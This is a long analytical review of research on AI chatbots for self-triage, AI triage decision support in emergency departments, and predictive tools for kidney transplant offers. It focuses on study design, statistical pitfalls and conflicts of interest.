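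Small errors add up over a conversation. If a chart had eight questions and errors were independent, the chatbot would pick the right chart and complete it without a mistake about 79% of the time (0.847 × 0.991⁸). A wrong chart may still lead to the right advice, and Liu and colleagues expect a finished system to also offer people three other likely charts. The chatbot's response also counted as "acceptable" if it stayed on the same question when a reply seemed uncertain, which it did for about 76% of vague replies. This is cautious, but a frightened person might give up if asked the same question twice.

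In both the ChatGPT Health test and the flowchart study, clinicians or language models prepared the text that the tool received. Neither study observed patients making decisions, and nobody had to act on the tool's answer.

### The person using the tool

On average, laypeople judge urgency only a little less accurately than these tools. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of self-triage. Accuracy ranged from 47 to 62% for laypeople and from 58 to 76% for language models. For symptom checkers it ranged from 12 to 90%, so accuracy depends heavily on which one a person uses.

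Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested whether a tool improves a layperson's decision. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 cases, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw the advice of either Ada, one of the better symptom checkers, or ChatGPT, and chose again. The table shows how many chose correctly:

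| | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Before seeing any advice, participants wanted medical help for most of the cases they could have treated at home. Most of Ada's benefit came from correcting this tendency. Of the 80 people who changed their answer with Ada, 48 chose less urgent care. ChatGPT made the tendency worse, and 39 of the 50 people who changed their answer after reading its advice chose more urgent care.

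Results for emergencies improved with both tools, but only by four or five people, which could be due to chance. The percentages imply that only 22 people in each group read about an emergency. Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so people did better with Ada than without it but somewhat worse than Ada alone, the usual pattern in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, mostly from their own networks, while they used one of the tools. People who felt sure of their first answer saw little reason to look anything up. Others compared the advice with their own past illnesses and accepted it if it matched. When a tool listed many possible causes or contradicted what they believed, some decided to see a doctor quickly because they could not sort it out. This may explain why ChatGPT's advice made people less likely to choose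 self-care, though the interviewees were not in the trial.

In the trial, the researchers entered the cases themselves and showed participants the result, so participants could not describe the symptoms badly.

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describe a larger randomised trial in which participants held the conversation themselves. The 1,298 participants in the UK read scenarios by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which reproduces the publisher's news release, gives the results:

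| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The gap is about 60 points for identifying conditions but only about 12 for choosing a course of action, which matters more for triage. The chatbots alone chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, so participants would have made the same errors even if they had described every case perfectly and followed the advice exactly. Poor communication was therefore only part of the problem. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may give better advice, but better models do not help much if users leave out important facts.

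### Where the accuracy is lost

The first loss occurs when people describe their symptoms. Bean and colleagues found that participants often did not know what to tell the chatbot, and in 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The ChatGPT Health test suggests how much missing facts can matter. In cases suitable for monitoring at home, the tool over-triaged in 34% of responses when it had measurements and in 95% when it had only symptoms and history. Some of that caution is reasonable, because a normal test result can rule out a danger that symptoms alone cannot, but most people at home have no blood test results to report.

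Extra information can also do harm. In one of the suicide scenarios in the same test, the person had identified a method. A crisis-support message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included measurements such as laboratory results. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included a statement of false reassurance or alarm, compared with 3.3% when it did not.

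A chatbot can ask about missing facts. To test whether models do this, Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from medical consultations and similar sources so that the patient's information arrived in stages. They ran 11 models on 269 of these stages, with a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so. More often, the models recommended care too early. The benchmark has weaknesses, since GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the responses, and the people who checked doubtful cases were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee.

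Fraile Navarro and colleagues found something similar in their free-text answers. About 37% of the answers asked the patient a direct question, while 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient would have to check. A typical answer might tell someone with diabetes to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar is above a certain level, which is sensible advice for a person with a glucose meter but leaves someone without one to decide what to do.

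The person then has to find the recommendation in the answer. Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT in May 2026. The reply began with advice to sit down and sip water, then listed about a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance, followed by possible causes. The questions needed to tell these situations apart came only at the end. Every part may be correct, but a dizzy person could stop reading after the advice about water or panic at the list of symptoms. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to distinguish them.

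### Accepting wrong advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about common health problems in August 2025. Five of the answers were inaccurate. The share who nevertheless agreed that the advice was accurate varied with the problem:

| Problem | Judged the wrong advice accurate | Judged it inaccurate |
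|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11% | 77% |
| Child with a high fever | 17% | 71% |
| Rash | 22% | 58% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 42% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 42% |

Participants did worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, where a mistake could be dangerous. But each problem had only one wrong answer, so the difference may reflect how obvious each error was. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which answers were accurate, without having a clinician check them, and they showed everyone the answers in the same order.

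Age, confidence with health information and past use of chatbots for medical advice were not clearly linked to how much people trusted the answers. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. A separate paper, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, describes an MIT study in which people often trusted AI's medical advice even when it was wrong, and trusted it more than advice from clinicians.

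Asking the chatbot to rate its confidence would probably not help laypeople notice when it underestimates urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the models gave a high confidence rating in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

### Whether people act on the advice

All of these experiments measure only what people say they would do. Someone who selects "see a doctor" in an online survey does not have to find an appointment, pay for it or miss work. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues ignored the chatbot's guidance, and people may do this more often when following it takes time or money.

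There is little evidence from real use. Kopka and colleagues cite a study of symptom checker users, which suggested that the tools may make people feel their problem is less urgent. The researchers could not re-examine the cases, so nobody knows whether the users were right to feel reassured. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on how people use ChatGPT Health when the journal's editors asked for it.

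*More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients who kept diaries of how they used language models. One participant consulted two models, and when both recommended an immediate ear examination, she promptly sought care. Chatbot advice can therefore lead someone to see a doctor, but a diary study of people who already use chatbots cannot show how often this happens, or how often a reassuring answer keeps someone from seeking care they need.

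A trial could measure whether a chatbot changes what people with real symptoms do by giving a randomly chosen group access to it, then checking everyone's medical records. The trial would have to be very large. If 1% of users had an emergency and the chatbot changed what one in ten of those people did, researchers would need 50,000 chatbot users to find 50 emergencies in which it changed the person's decision.

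## Studies of AI triage in working emergency departments

Emergency departments record each patient's triage level and what happened next, so researchers can study real decisions instead of asking people what they would do. Few researchers have studied how triage software changes care in these departments. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies, published between 2020 and 2025, the largest with 22,272 patients. Researchers much more often test a model on records of past patients, where no nurse sees its predictions.

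### Models tested without a nurse

Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of how well AI triage models predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874, so the models gave a patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than one who did not about 87% of the time. Results varied so much between the studies that the AUC in a new hospital could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models had an AUC 0.065 to 0.12 higher than conventional triage.

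The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital also has to choose the score at which a patient moves up the queue, and the AUC is the same whichever score it chooses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, and the scores of the critically ill patients and the others follow bell curves of the same width. At one cut-off, a model with an AUC of 0.874 could flag 158 of the 200, along with about 2,050 patients who are not critically ill. At a lower cut-off, it would flag 190 of the 200 and about 5,000 of the others, which would put about half of all patients in the urgent queue.

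Ashour projects that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures depend on assumed cut-offs and rates of illness and were not observed in a hospital. Both numbers would be smaller if nurses ignored some of the warnings.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model identified the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases at initial triage, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for two physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model works with "the messy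 real-world data of the emergency department".

The result is impressive, but it concerns diagnosis rather than triage. The model and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. A list that includes both a heart attack and indigestion may contain the right answer, but the nurse still has to decide whether the patient can wait. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in the newsletter youcanknowthings, points out that the physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and that the difference between their performance and the model's had disappeared by the time of admission. No clinician used the model to make a decision, so the study cannot show whether the model's advice would have improved one. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials.

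### Nurses and a model predicting the same admissions

For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses at six hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions, made in September and October 2024, with predictions for the same patients from a model trained on earlier visits. The nurses did not use the model's predictions, so the study did not test the model as decision support.

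How the model compares with the nurses depends on its cut-off:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of admissions predicted | Share of predicted admissions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, cut-off at 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, cut-off at 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |

With the lower cut-off, the model did better than the nurses on all three measures. With the higher cut-off, it was even more accurate but missed more than half of the admissions.

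Accuracy is a poor guide here because most patients go home. The hospitals admitted about 19% of these patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 80.6% of the time, only one percentage point less than the nurses. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, 2025), nurses in a community emergency department were 85.8% accurate but predicted only 36.6% of admissions. They were more accurate than the Mount Sinai nurses but predicted a much smaller share of admissions.

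Nover and colleagues also combined the model's predictions with the nurses'. The combination was 86.2% accurate, slightly worse than the model's 86.7%, and they concluded that the nurses' predictions added nothing. Their method may have made this result likely. They counted a model estimate above 50% as a vote for admission, gave the nurse a vote too, and predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were for it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission. A nurse could then overrule the model's prediction that a patient would be admitted, but could not add a patient the model had missed.

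Nurses predicted admission for 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and 14.3% of the others, so this prediction was about 4.5 times as common among admitted patients. If the model gives a patient a 40% chance of admission, the vote is a no whatever the nurse thinks. Under Bayes' rule, a nurse's yes would raise that chance to 75% if her evidence were independent of the model's.

However, the model's inputs included the urgency level the nurse had just assigned and the notes she had written. Its estimate therefore already reflected much of what she knew, so combining it with her prediction could count the same information twice. This overlap could explain why her prediction added little, but it also means that "the model alone" depended on a nurse. If a hospital removed nurses from triage because of this result, the model would lose some of its best information.

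Better predictions of admission could help a hospital prepare beds earlier, but a false prediction could keep a bed empty while another patient waits for one. Nover and colleagues did not test the model in live use, so they cannot say which effect would be larger.

### A suggested urgency level at three hospitals

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) studied nurses who saw a model's advice. The study covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. It compared visits in the 180 days before each department adopted the software with visits in the 180 days after. The departments adopted it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

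Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic study of the same departments, describe how it works. The software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. It then estimates three probabilities:

- that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care
- that the patient will need emergency surgery
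- that the hospital will admit the patient

If either of the first two is high enough, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it suggests level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the suggested level within seconds, with a written explanation based on the factors that most affected the estimate. She says whether she agrees and assigns a level herself.

The mix of levels changed considerably. The figures for levels 1 and 2 follow from the others:

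| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, nurses also became better at recognising patients who would need critical care, and patients reached their first care area sooner. The improvement in recognition is more convincing because the share of patients in levels 1 and 2 fell. Nurses seem to have chosen the urgent patients better, unless the patients themselves had become easier to tell apart. Rating more people as urgent could also have caught more critically ill patients, but it would have increased over-triage and raised the share in levels 1 and 2.

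The move toward levels 4 and 5 is harder to interpret. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a patient who needs blood tests and an X-ray belongs in level 3 even if they will almost certainly go home. The software might suggest level 4 for the same patient because it uses the chance of admission instead of the number of resources the patient needs. So some of the patients who moved down may not have been over-triaged before, and the nurses may have started to use a different definition of level 4 rather than correcting mistakes. This could still be a good change, since departments often treat less urgent patients in a separate fast track, but it creates a risk for any patient whom the software wrongly moves out of the middle group.

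### What else changed between the two periods

A comparison of the 180 days before with the 180 days after also compares different seasons. A department that began using AI triage in May would compare winter and spring with summer and autumn, when patients arrive with different illnesses. The pandemic was also changing emergency care in those years. Adjusting for the differences the researchers had measured reduced the fall in the median stay from 19 minutes to 15.6, but unmeasured differences could still have affected the result.

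Levin and colleagues credit the shorter stays with creating room for 9.6% more visits, but the counts in their paper leave some doubt about this. The counts exclude patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit them or send them home. These patients accounted for 2.3% of visits before the software and 2.2% after it. If the department had mainly gained room for people who used to give up waiting, this share should have fallen more. Almost all of the growth came from more people arriving. Shorter waits might have attracted some of them, but attendance may simply have been recovering from the pandemic.

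The departments handled 9% more arrivals with a shorter median stay, and Levin and colleagues report that they did so without adding staff or space. The software may have contributed to this improvement, but how much is uncertain.

Taylor and colleagues used later events, such as a transfer to intensive care, to judge whether a triage level had been right. They did not establish whether seeing patients sooner prevented deaths or lasting harm, and they leave this question to future research.

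### Nurses who agreed with the software

Taylor and colleagues divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the software. Nurses who often agreed with it generally did better than the software would have done alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. A hospital manager might conclude that nurses should agree with it more often.

However, good nurses would agree with good software more often than weaker nurses would, even if none of them ever looked at it. Suppose software is right about 80% of patients on a yes-or-no question, and two nurses who never see its answers are right about 90% and 60%. If their mistakes are independent of the software's, the better nurse will match it 74% of the time and the weaker one 56%. As in the study, the better nurse is more accurate than the software and the weaker one is less accurate.

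This explanation fits the pattern better than simple obedience does. A nurse who copied every suggestion would be exactly as accurate as the software. Nurses who often agreed with the software but were more accurate must have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed, which took knowledge the software did not have. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support).

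The nurses could also be seeing different cases. A nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles will agree with the software, and be right, more often than one who sees frail patients with vague complaints.

Records from before nurses had the software could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could calculate what the software would have suggested for each of those patients and how often each nurse's rating matched. The software probably influenced a nurse whose agreement rose from 60% to 75% once she had it, but probably not one whose agreement was 75% all along. The nurses' accuracy in that earlier period would also show whether those who later agreed often with the software were already more accurate.

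Taylor and colleagues take the results as support for leaving the decision to people. That is reasonable for the nurses who were more accurate than the software, though a useful human-AI team would also have to be more accurate than those nurses working without it. For patients whose nurses seldom agreed with the software, the triage level it recommended would have been better on average. Telling those nurses to follow the software might help, but so might training them, and this study cannot show which would work.

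### The researchers' commercial interests

Some of the researchers had a stake in the result. The diagnostics company Beckman Coulter advertises the software, called TriageGO, to American hospitals in *The Future of Triage is Here*. Three members of Taylor's team, Jeremiah Hinson, Scott Levin and Benjamin Steinhart, list Beckman Coulter as an affiliation in a companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). In the economic study, all three list Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter.

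That study's estimate of the financial gain depends heavily on what the researchers assume about costs. Revenue rose by $15.4 million after the software arrived. Of that, $12.6 million counts as extra operating margin if most of a department's costs stay the same when more patients come, but only $0.9 million does if every visit costs the same amount. In a department with more demand than it can meet, software that made it 5% more efficient would be worth up to $66.02 per visit under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second. Levin and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the first. It may well describe a hospital's finances better, but a hospital that uses it could also justify paying 14 times as much for the software.

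The calculation assumes that the software caused the extra visits, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates would change if something else contributed. This is a reason to want a replication, though it doesn't make the data wrong. The replication should be done by people who don't work for the company that sells the software, preferably at hospitals outside this health system, since the algorithms were tailored to each site.

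### When nurses overrule a computer

A Canadian study from about 2022 examined how often nurses changed triage levels calculated by software. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, the software calculated a level on Canada's triage scale for each of 229,744 visits to a large emergency department. Nurses changed 19,566 of the levels (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. The software applied an existing triage scale, so it was probably closer to an electronic checklist than to the machine-learning models above.

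The researchers checked the changed levels against later deaths, admissions and requests for an intensive care consultation. Among patients whose level the nurses had changed, those the nurses placed in the two least urgent levels had fewer of these events than those the software had placed there. Those the nurses placed in the two most urgent levels had at least as many events as those the software had placed there. Overall, the nurses seem to have changed the levels in the right direction, and most importantly, they identified sick patients whom the software had rated as less urgent.

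As in the Californian study of triage errors, later events are an imperfect check on a triage rating. A doctor who sees "level 2" on the screen may be more likely to admit the patient, and a patient moved to a more urgent level may survive because treatment came sooner.

The comparison also leaves out the other 91.5% of visits, in which the nurse agreed with the software and may sometimes have accepted a mistake. A nurse who overrules the software only when she is certain could be right almost every time she changes a level and still miss most of the software's errors. Finding those errors would mean looking for patients who became critically ill after both the software and the nurse had rated them as less urgent.

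The design of the software may affect how often nurses overrule it. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, an older Canadian study, describes a program that let nurses overrule its score and give an explanation, such as "pain score not equal to presentation". Researchers could check which explanations were followed by serious illness. But giving an explanation takes slightly more effort than accepting the score, which might discourage a nurse with a vague suspicion from overruling it on a busy shift.

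### Responding to an alert

Software can monitor patients after triage and alert staff to possible sepsis or other deterioration. The share of alerts that clinicians act on is a poor measure of how well they use them. In the invented ward described earlier, 10% of patients deteriorate, and an alarm sounds for 80% of them and for 10% of the others, so 47% of alarms are true. Clinicians who acted on 47% of the alarms might have picked exactly the true ones or chosen at random.

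Doctors respond sooner when the case is clear, and clear cases may have a better outlook for other reasons. A difference in deaths between patients whose doctors responded promptly and patients whose doctors did not may therefore not be due to the prompt response. The same problem affects comparisons between nurses who agreed with the software and nurses who disagreed.

An invented example with 1,000 septic patients shows how misleading this can be. Half have obvious signs and half are frail people whose symptoms could have several causes. The speed of the response makes no difference to anyone's survival:

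| | Obvious sepsis | Unclear sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of dying | 8% | 20% |
| Prompt response to the alert | 80% | 30% |

About 11% of the patients with a prompt response die, compared with 17% of the others. This difference arises only because the two groups contain different mixtures of patients, but it makes the alert seem to have saved lives. If doctors instead hurry to the patients who look closest to death, patients with a prompt response may die more often even when the response helps. Adjusting for age and vital signs would reduce the problem, but doctors may have reacted to something that nobody recorded.

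A doctor who already suspects sepsis may order antibiotics just before or after the alert appears. In the record, this will look like a prompt response to the alert, although the doctor would have ordered them anyway.

Random assignment would deal with all of these problems. The software could calculate every patient's risk but show the alert for only a randomly chosen half of those who trigger it. Researchers would then compare all the patients whose alerts were shown with all those whose alerts were hidden. The first group would need to include patients whose doctors ignored the alert, because leaving them out would bring back the original bias.

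A trial of whether showing clinicians an alert reduces deaths would need to be large. Suppose 14% of patients who trigger the alert die when clinicians don't see it. If showing it speeds up treatment for one in five of these patients, and faster treatment cuts their risk of death by a quarter, overall mortality falls only to 13.3%. Researchers would need about 75,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could find no clear effect on deaths even if the alert worked, so it would have to rely on outcomes that can be measured in more patients, such as the time until antibiotics.

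### Randomising triage

Randomising individual patients in a trial of triage software would create a new bias, because patients in a queue affect each other's waits. If the software moves one patient ahead of another, the first might wait ten minutes less and the second ten minutes more. If the first patient were in the software group and the second in the comparison group, the trial would show a benefit of 20 minutes, although the average wait had not changed. Any harm to the second patient from the delay would also count in the software's favour.

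A department could avoid this by using the software in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others, then comparing waits and outcomes for all patients who came in each set of weeks. Seasons would affect both sets about equally. But nurses who had learned from the software might keep applying what they learned in the weeks without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Hospitals that plan to install the software anyway could instead randomize the order in which departments receive it. The departments that Taylor and colleagues studied also adopted it one after another, but there were only three, so chance could have strongly affected the results even if the order had been random.

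## Transplant offers studied by experiment, pilot and natural experiment

The online workers who allocated hypothetical kidneys chose between two patients. A transplant team more often decides whether to accept a kidney offered for one patient or wait for a better one while the patient stays on dialysis and may die.

*Information Processing*, an economics working paper (Stubblefield, 2024), describes how kidney offers work in the United States. Transplant teams typically have one hour to decide on an offer. Declining does not lower a patient's place in the queue, and patients often learn of a refusal only afterwards. The median patient who dies on the waiting list has had 16 offers declined. This figure does not prove that the refusals were mistakes, because it leaves out patients who received a better kidney after their teams had declined several.

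### Why two predictions matter

To decide whether to accept a kidney, a transplant team needs to know how long the next offer will take and how dangerous the wait is for the patient. Suppose the offered kidney would work for eight years and a better one for 11. If the better one will probably arrive within a year, and the patient has a 10% chance of dying or becoming too ill for surgery before then, waiting gives an average of 9.9 years with a working kidney (0.9 × 11), so the team should decline the offer. If the wait is four years and that chance is 35%, waiting gives only about 7.2 years, so the team should accept.

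This calculation ignores the years on dialysis, but those years matter to patients. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes a study in which Mehrotra and colleagues asked 605 patients about hypothetical offers. The average patient would accept a kidney expected to last 6.5 years to avoid waiting two more years for one expected to last 11. If the goal were to maximize years with a working kidney, that choice would make sense only if the chance of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant during the wait were above 41%. Younger patients and those not yet on dialysis were more willing to wait, so the right decision also depends on what the patient wants.

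Since January 2023, American teams have been able to see both predictions when evaluating an offer for an adult. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that then ran the national transplant network under a federal contract, developed the tool with the consultancy Accenture. According to UNOS's *Available now* (2023), the tool shows how long 50% and 90% of similar patients would wait for a kidney of a chosen quality, and the patient's risk of dying in that time. The two waiting times can be far apart. For example, if suitable offers arrived at a constant average rate and half of patients had one within six months, it would take about 20 months for 90% to have one.

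Both predictions concern what happens after a refusal, so the team still has to judge how well the patient would do with the offered kidney. In *A kidney offer acceptance decision tool to inform the decision to accept*, Wey, Salkowski and colleagues describe a different tool that estimates survival after accepting or refusing the offer.

### Sixteen simulated offers

The developers tested the idea in the summer of 2021, before they built the tool. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance* (2023), McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues showed simulated offers to 53 transplant professionals and varied what appeared on the screen. Slides from a developers' webinar, *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023), list 16 offers and include 21 surgeons and 25 coordinators or administrators among the participants, so most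 were not surgeons.

Participants agreed with each other more and were more confident when they saw predictions of the time to a better offer and of the patient's risk of death. Agreement and confidence also rose when participants saw the chance of dying instead of the chance of surviving. Participants decided faster when they saw a graph of the patient's outlook after accepting or refusing the offer, but their decisions did not change.

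According to the slides, the predicted wait and the graph also improved acceptance decisions and reduced the "error rate". This is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which McCulloh and colleagues found that the graph had no effect on the decision itself. An error rate also requires a correct answer for each offer, and the slides do not give the standard used to determine it. The results for agreement and confidence are better supported.

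### What agreement can hide

More agreement among surgeons could benefit patients. If two surgeons would treat the same offer differently, a patient's chance of a transplant depends partly on which of them is on duty. If their mistakes also scatter around the right answer, reducing the scatter makes decisions better on average.

But a prediction can make people agree on the wrong answer. Suppose the true wait for a better kidney is 24 months. Without a prediction, professionals' guesses average 24 months, with a standard deviation of 12. When they see a prediction of 12 months, their guesses average 12 months, with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, rises from 144 (0 + 144) to 148 (144 + 4), so the guesses are slightly less accurate even though they agree much more closely.

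Before December 2023, many of the tool's predicted waits were probably too short, which would have made declining a kidney look safer than it was. UNOS's *Now available* (2024) reports that an update that month made the predictions more realistic and lengthened the predicted wait for most offers.

The result for wording is another reason not to equate agreement with quality. A 20% chance of dying means the same as an 80% chance of surviving, so participants who saw the first version had no extra information about the patient. The wording may have helped them understand the number, or it may have frightened them all into the same choice.

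### The pilot in 15 programmes

The developers then tried the tool on real offers, giving 15 transplant programmes access to it from February to December 2022 in the mobile version of DonorNet, the system through which teams receive offers. UNOS's *Predictive analytics* reports that these programmes' acceptance rate for offers they viewed in the mobile application rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, a relative increase of 17%.

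The acceptance rate depends on which offers people opened on their phones. A team that viewed 1,000 offers and accepted 168 would have a rate of 16.8%. If it stopped opening 147 offers it would have refused anyway and accepted the same 168 kidneys, its rate would rise to 19.7% with no additional transplants. UNOS also launched a separate tool, Offer Filters, nationally in 2022. If programmes used it to screen out such offers, it could have raised their acceptance rates in the same way.

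A comparison group helps account for changes that affected all programmes. *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet*, a presentation from the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), explains that each pilot programme was matched with one without the tool, based on location, number of transplants and the racial diversity of the waiting list. UNOS reports that a risk-adjusted comparison found that the tool was helping to increase acceptance, but it does not give the size of the effect. Matching also cannot remove every difference, such as how eager a programme's staff already were to accept more kidneys.

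Shortly before the national launch, UNOS reported that analyses of the pilot found "no unintended effects on acceptance rates". This does not rule out an increase, which UNOS intended. UNOS helped to build the tool, promoted it as a way to raise acceptance and reported the results, so an independent analysis would be stronger evidence.

Comments from users suggest that the tool can support a decision to accept or decline an offer. In UNOS's *Predicting the future to help patients today*, a surgeon in Connecticut describes using it to judge whether to wait for a better match. A physician assistant in California recalls that his team hesitated over a kidney from the other side of the country, then accepted it partly because of the predicted wait. He thought this might have saved the patient six months to more than a year of waiting. UNOS chose these examples for publicity, and nobody can know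 when that patient's next offer would have come.

National figures cannot easily show whether the tool changed acceptance, because too much else changed at once. UNOS's *Nation's transplant system acts to maximize organ use* (2023) announced the tool alongside a six-month project to help hospitals accept more organs. According to OPTN, 83 programmes volunteered for that project, and in July 2023 the network began reviewing acceptance rates as part of its performance monitoring. Either change could raise acceptance even if nobody looked at a prediction. A recent change in allocation rules may have had the opposite effect, as Mohan (2025) links it to a sharp increase in refusals before a kidney is placed.

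An earlier improvement project shows why offer acceptance is a poor proxy for patients' outcomes. Wey, Foutz and colleagues (2020) evaluated two groups of programmes that joined the project in 2017. The first group accepted more offers and performed more transplants than programmes outside the project, but the second did not clearly do so. The project had no notable effect on the number of kidneys transplanted per donor or on deaths among waiting patients. A programme can accept more kidneys by taking ones that another programme would have used.

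### A score with no new information

The prediction tool gave teams estimates they did not previously have. An earlier change to the same system only summarised facts that were already there.

The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) combines ten facts about the donor, such as age, diabetes and cause of death, into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 80 means that the kidney's estimated risk of failure is higher than that of about 80% of the kidneys recovered in the previous year. From 26 March 2012, every kidney offer showed the score just after the donor's age.

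The facts needed to calculate it had been on the screen all along. Stubblefield could therefore calculate the score for earlier offers too, and test whether it predicted teams' decisions better once they could see it. He analysed 27.1 million offers made between January 2010 and December 2014, out of a dataset of about 28 million. In simplified form, his model is:

chance of acceptance = a × score + b × (score, if displayed) + other factors

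The number *a* measures how strongly teams favoured kidneys with better scores before the display changed, which they could do because they already saw the donor's age and health. *b* measures how much stronger that preference became afterwards. The other factors include the patient's age and time on dialysis, the transplant centre, and any general change in acceptance after March 2012, so a rise in acceptance of kidneys of every quality would not count as an effect of the score.

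Before the change, teams were about 26 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney at the 90th percentile than one at the 10th. Afterwards, the gap was 1.56 points wider, so the display strengthened the existing preference for lower-percentile kidneys by about 6%.

The score added no facts about the donor, so new information cannot explain the effect, but other changes over time might. The analysis compares more than two years before the score was displayed with more than two years after, and the patients receiving offers became healthier on average between the two periods. If that allowed their doctors to be choosier, it may explain part of the effect. Accounting for differences between transplant centres also raised the estimate from about 0.7 points to 1.56, so its size is uncertain. One check would be to rerun the analysis as if the score had appeared in March 2011 and see whether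 the model finds an effect then.

There is also less evidence than the number of offers suggests, because the offers came from 37,546 donors and many teams were judging the same kidneys.

### Toward a flawed formula

Laypeople gave other facts a different weight once they saw a survival prediction, and transplant teams did something similar. Stubblefield compared kidneys with the same score but different donor characteristics. If teams judged kidneys exactly as the formula does, a characteristic would make no further difference to acceptance. The table shows the difference it did make, in percentage points:

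| Donor characteristic | Before the score appeared | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donation after the heart had stopped | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| Black donor | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Hepatitis C | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Diabetes | −1.3 | −1.5 |

Teams moved toward the formula on the first two characteristics, but they went from penalising hepatitis C less than the formula did to penalising it more. They may have been double counting, since the score already includes the infection. Stubblefield raises the same possibility for diabetes, but physicians may instead have known something that the formula leaves out.

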